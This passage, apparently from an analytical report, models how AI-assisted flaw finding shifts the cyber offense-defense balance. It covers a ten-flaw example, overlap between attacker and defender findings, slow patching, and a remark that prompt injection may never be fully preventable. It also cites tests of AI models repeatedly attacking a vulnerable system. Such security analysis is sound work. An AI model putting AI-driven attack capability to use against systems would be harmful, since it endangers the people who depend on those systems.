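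With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has on average 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 1.6 when each finds two, and 2.5 when each finds five. The average then drops to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use most of those it finds, but at high effort the defender has closed nearly all ten.

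Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. They note that the two sides may find the same flaws more often with automated tools than with human searchers, and show that this overlap would help the defender. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, the period that favours attackers could therefore be shorter or milder.

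The evidence for such overlap is mixed. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes tests in which four AI models each attacked the same system 100 times. Every model's strategy and success varied substantially from run to run, so two people using the same model would not necessarily find the same flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found more overlap. Of 56 flaws given to 14 models, only two were fixed by just one model. However, that study used older models and tested their ability to repair flaws rather than find them.

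Random variation alone can reproduce the pattern. Suppose the attacker and defender use the same model, which has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw on each run. The chance that only the attacker finds the flaw rises from 21% after one run each to 25% after two, then falls to 14% after five and below 3% after ten. A defender with a similar model can therefore catch up by running it often enough, unless the attacker has a stronger model or a much larger budget.

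Slow repairs can undo that gain. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that finding more flaws with AI does not automatically increase the capacity to fix them. Suppose both sides find nine of the ten flaws. If the defender fixes all nine, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If the defender fixes only one in ten of the flaws it finds, roughly the rate for Anthropic's reports to maintainers, the attacker has about eight. In that case, using the same AI model as the attacker gives the defender almost no advantage.

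The argument also holds only if a full defence at any one point works almost perfectly. That is roughly true of a patched flaw, but not of prompt injection, which the NCSC thinks may never be fully preventable. More spending on filters might therefore never give the defender the advantage against it.

Several experts expect a similar sequence. *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, from the National Academies, an American body that advises on science, gives a worrying short-term outlook and a cautiously hopeful longer-term one. *Deception and Detection*, in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from AI automation than attackers. Neither prediction relies on a single measure of which side is ahead, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to cost, damage or difficulty. It suggests that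 asking which side the balance favours may not be very useful. In Choi's example, the firm does better on one of these measures because breaches become rarer, but worse on another.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also points out that only defenders who increase their effort gain the later advantage. If a defender in the ten-flaw example keeps finding one flaw while the attacker goes from finding one to five and then ten, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 0.9 to 4.5 to 9.
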